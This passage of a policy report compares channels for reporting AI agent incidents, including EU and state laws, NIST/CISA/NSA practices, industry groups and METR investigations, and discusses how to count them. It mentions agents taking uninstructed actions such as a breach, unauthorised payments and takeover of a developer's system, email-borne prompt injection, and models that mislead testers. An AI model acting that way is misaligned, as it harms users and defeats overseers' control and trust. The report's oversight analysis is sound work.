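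It's also unclear what protection developers would get. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic account of a Bloomberg report, says officials at the November meeting urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months, possibly longer, to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* says the relief is for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks. CNA's account is closer to Geller's and mentions encouraging banks, energy firms and other critical services to come forward without fear of legal consequences. If Geller is right, the relief would have helped Hugging Face but not OpenAI.

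A temporary waiver for developers would also complicate trend analysis. If companies reported more freely for 12 months and then became cautious again, the count would rise and fall with the waiver. They have some reason for caution, because according to Shorouk News the Force includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which had begun preparing for legal action against AI companies.

Outside audits could also improve the data. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* covers an interview in which Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Force, suggested such audits and said the government wouldn't simply wait for companies to report on themselves. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum standards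 for internal controls by the end of January. Those milestones concern controls rather than incident counts, but an auditor with access to a developer's logs could also confirm how many runs the developer had made and how many of them it had searched, which nobody outside the company can check at present.

### The voluntary federal practices

The day after the Force's first meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The practices contain the most useful definition in any of these channels.

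According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that keep it under human oversight. An incident can count even if nobody outside the developer is harmed. The Hugging Face breach would clearly count, and so would the visa applications, an unauthorised payment, or an agent's takeover of one of the developer's own systems. The practices also cover near misses.

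Actions that an outsider provoked don't count as uninstructed. If someone hides commands in an email and an agent obeys them by deleting a customer's files, the agencies treat the agent as having followed instructions. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by an executive at the security company Mitiga, criticises this as a blind spot, because the victim loses the files either way. The separation makes sense for a baseline, though, because attacks on agents and agents overstepping their limits increase for different reasons. A developer should count both, but separately.

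Companies can share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST's AI centre, CAISSI, and with a security centre at the NSA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the agencies recommend telling the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. The agencies ask for details of individual events, but they also advise developers to attack their own monitors to see what gets through. A developer that did this systematically could estimate what share of attacks its monitors catch and report that figure with its incidents.

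The wider definition would certainly bring in more events. By TechRadar's count, four companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or testing between July and October 2026, while the author's own tally is over 80. Even people who follow these cases closely count them differently.

A federal record would have to use the dates of the events and count older events found in past logs separately. Thirty disclosures in four months is a pace of 90 a year, but many of the events happened earlier and surfaced only because the companies had begun searching old logs. The record should therefore not treat that pace as normal. If developers disclosed 30 new cases in all of 2027, incidents would appear to have fallen by two thirds when they might not have fallen at all.

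NIST is also working on the missing standards. More than 400 people attended its May 2026 workshop, and their recommendations included common reporting formats and consistent terms, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to update its main incident-response guidance, possibly with a separate part for malfunctions and other unintended actions, and to examine what information companies should share. This work could turn the October definition into a form that every developer fills in the same way.

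### What industry groups and investigators collect

The Frontier Model Forum is an obvious place to pool incident counts because it already has an agreement between six competing developers. So far, its members share details of vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities rather than counts, which helps an engineer at one company block an attack seen at another. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute said the details of how members used the agreement were unclear. In May 2026 the Forum reported that the first year had led to concrete safety improvements, but it gave no figures. It plans to admit other developers and explore sharing with governments.

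A newer proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), would explicitly cover near misses as well as incidents. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations convened by the chipmaker Nvidia, announced it on 4 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, companies would report confidentially, and no single vendor could control the findings. The draft asks for a first report within four business days. It offers no legal protection yet, so a company's lawyers would have to assume that its reports could be used in court.

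SAFE's main output would be guidance, such as reusable tests, detection rules and recommended settings. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, told Infosecurity Magazine that near misses would be its most valuable material, since an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. This is a good argument for collecting them, and a catalogue of near misses would show how agents fail, but estimating how often they fail would also require the number of runs.

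METR has investigated individual incidents at OpenAI and agreed to do the same at Anthropic. It collects far more information about each case than any other channel, including full transcripts and the agents' messages to one another. In the Hugging Face investigation, it also checked how much of the relevant activity its evidence covered. Regulators don't ask for anything comparable on their forms. But METR needs the developer's consent and chooses serious or interesting cases, so its investigations can't be used to estimate how often incidents occur. Its experience would be more useful for designing or auditing a common log.

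### How the channels compare

| Channel | Common definition | Near misses | Training and internal use | Exposure | Search effort | Totals for analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Only some deception | Partly | No | No | Yearly, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, California's | Only some deception | Partly | No | No | Yearly reports promised |
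| Super Intelligence Force | Not yet published | Undecided | Yes, in practice | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | No, only broad topics | Optional | Optional | No | No | No |
| SAFE (proposed) | Not yet | Yes | Not specified | No | No | No, only guidance |
| METR investigations | No, case by case | Sometimes | Yes | For single cases | For single cases | No |

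The voluntary federal practices meet three of the six conditions, more than any other channel, and California's law is the only one that guarantees a combined total of incidents. Combining the two wouldn't be enough, because the federal definition doesn't cover the incidents that California officials will add up.

An analyst also could not just add the channels' records together. A developer might report the same break-in to the EU, CAISSI and SAFE, and with the names removed it would look like three incidents. Each incident would need one identification number that every channel used.

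### Would GovAI's recommendations produce rates?

GovAI's brief, published on 18 September, makes seven recommendations. Mandatory reporting would extend to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace actions to the agent responsible, and produce plans for fixing failures, with follow-up and lessons for the whole industry. Governments would pilot safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.

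Several of the brief's seven proposals would improve a baseline considerably. Counting near misses could raise each developer's total from about four events a year to 80 or more. Better tracing would make it possible to attribute a victim's report to the right developer. Preserving data might matter most, because it would let developers run new monitors over old transcripts. But most of the proposals concern what investigators can learn from a case, and none includes collecting data on exposure or search effort. They would therefore produce more and better case reports, but not the data needed to calculate rates.

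The safe harbour could create a false trend. Suppose five developers have a combined 400 near misses a year and report half of them. If legal protection leads them to report 80%, the count rises from 200 to 320, an increase that chance would almost never produce, even though the agents behave exactly as before. The safe harbour would still be worthwhile for the extra reports, but analysts would need a new baseline or an estimate of how much reporting had increased.

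The Frontier Model Forum, which represents companies that would have to file the reports, opposes broad mandatory reporting. It argues that too many reports could make the serious ones harder to notice, that companies would interpret a vague definition differently, and that short deadlines would force them to report before they understood what had happened. It wants to keep near misses in voluntary channels and worries that broad legal duties would discourage companies from using them.

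These objections are reasonable when applied to a written report on every near miss, but much weaker when applied to a count. Five developers with 80 near misses each would file 400 reports a year, more than one a day, and someone would have to read them all. If each developer instead filed a count every quarter, there would be 20 returns a year, and nobody would need to establish a root cause within days. Differences in interpretation would also matter less, because a stratified comparison can tolerate them as long as each developer applies its own rule consistently. A sensible system might require full reports on serious incidents and only totals for near misses, with a few near misses picked at random for closer study.

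A count is easier to manipulate than a detailed report because nobody can see what went into it, so an inspector or auditor would have to check samples of the logs. Matias and Zhang warn that some models have learned to mislead testers and investigators, which makes the agents' own accounts of events unreliable for that check.

Calculating rates from the reports would also require the number of runs each quarter and the share of them searched, and preferably an estimate of the hit rate. Wei and Heim list estimating risks for insurance policies among the uses of incident reports, and an insurer pricing a policy for a company with a million agent runs a year needs these figures. The Super Intelligence Force is still designing its reporting process and could include them from the start. If it added them a few years later, no one could calculate rates for the earlier years unless developers had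 kept records of their runs.
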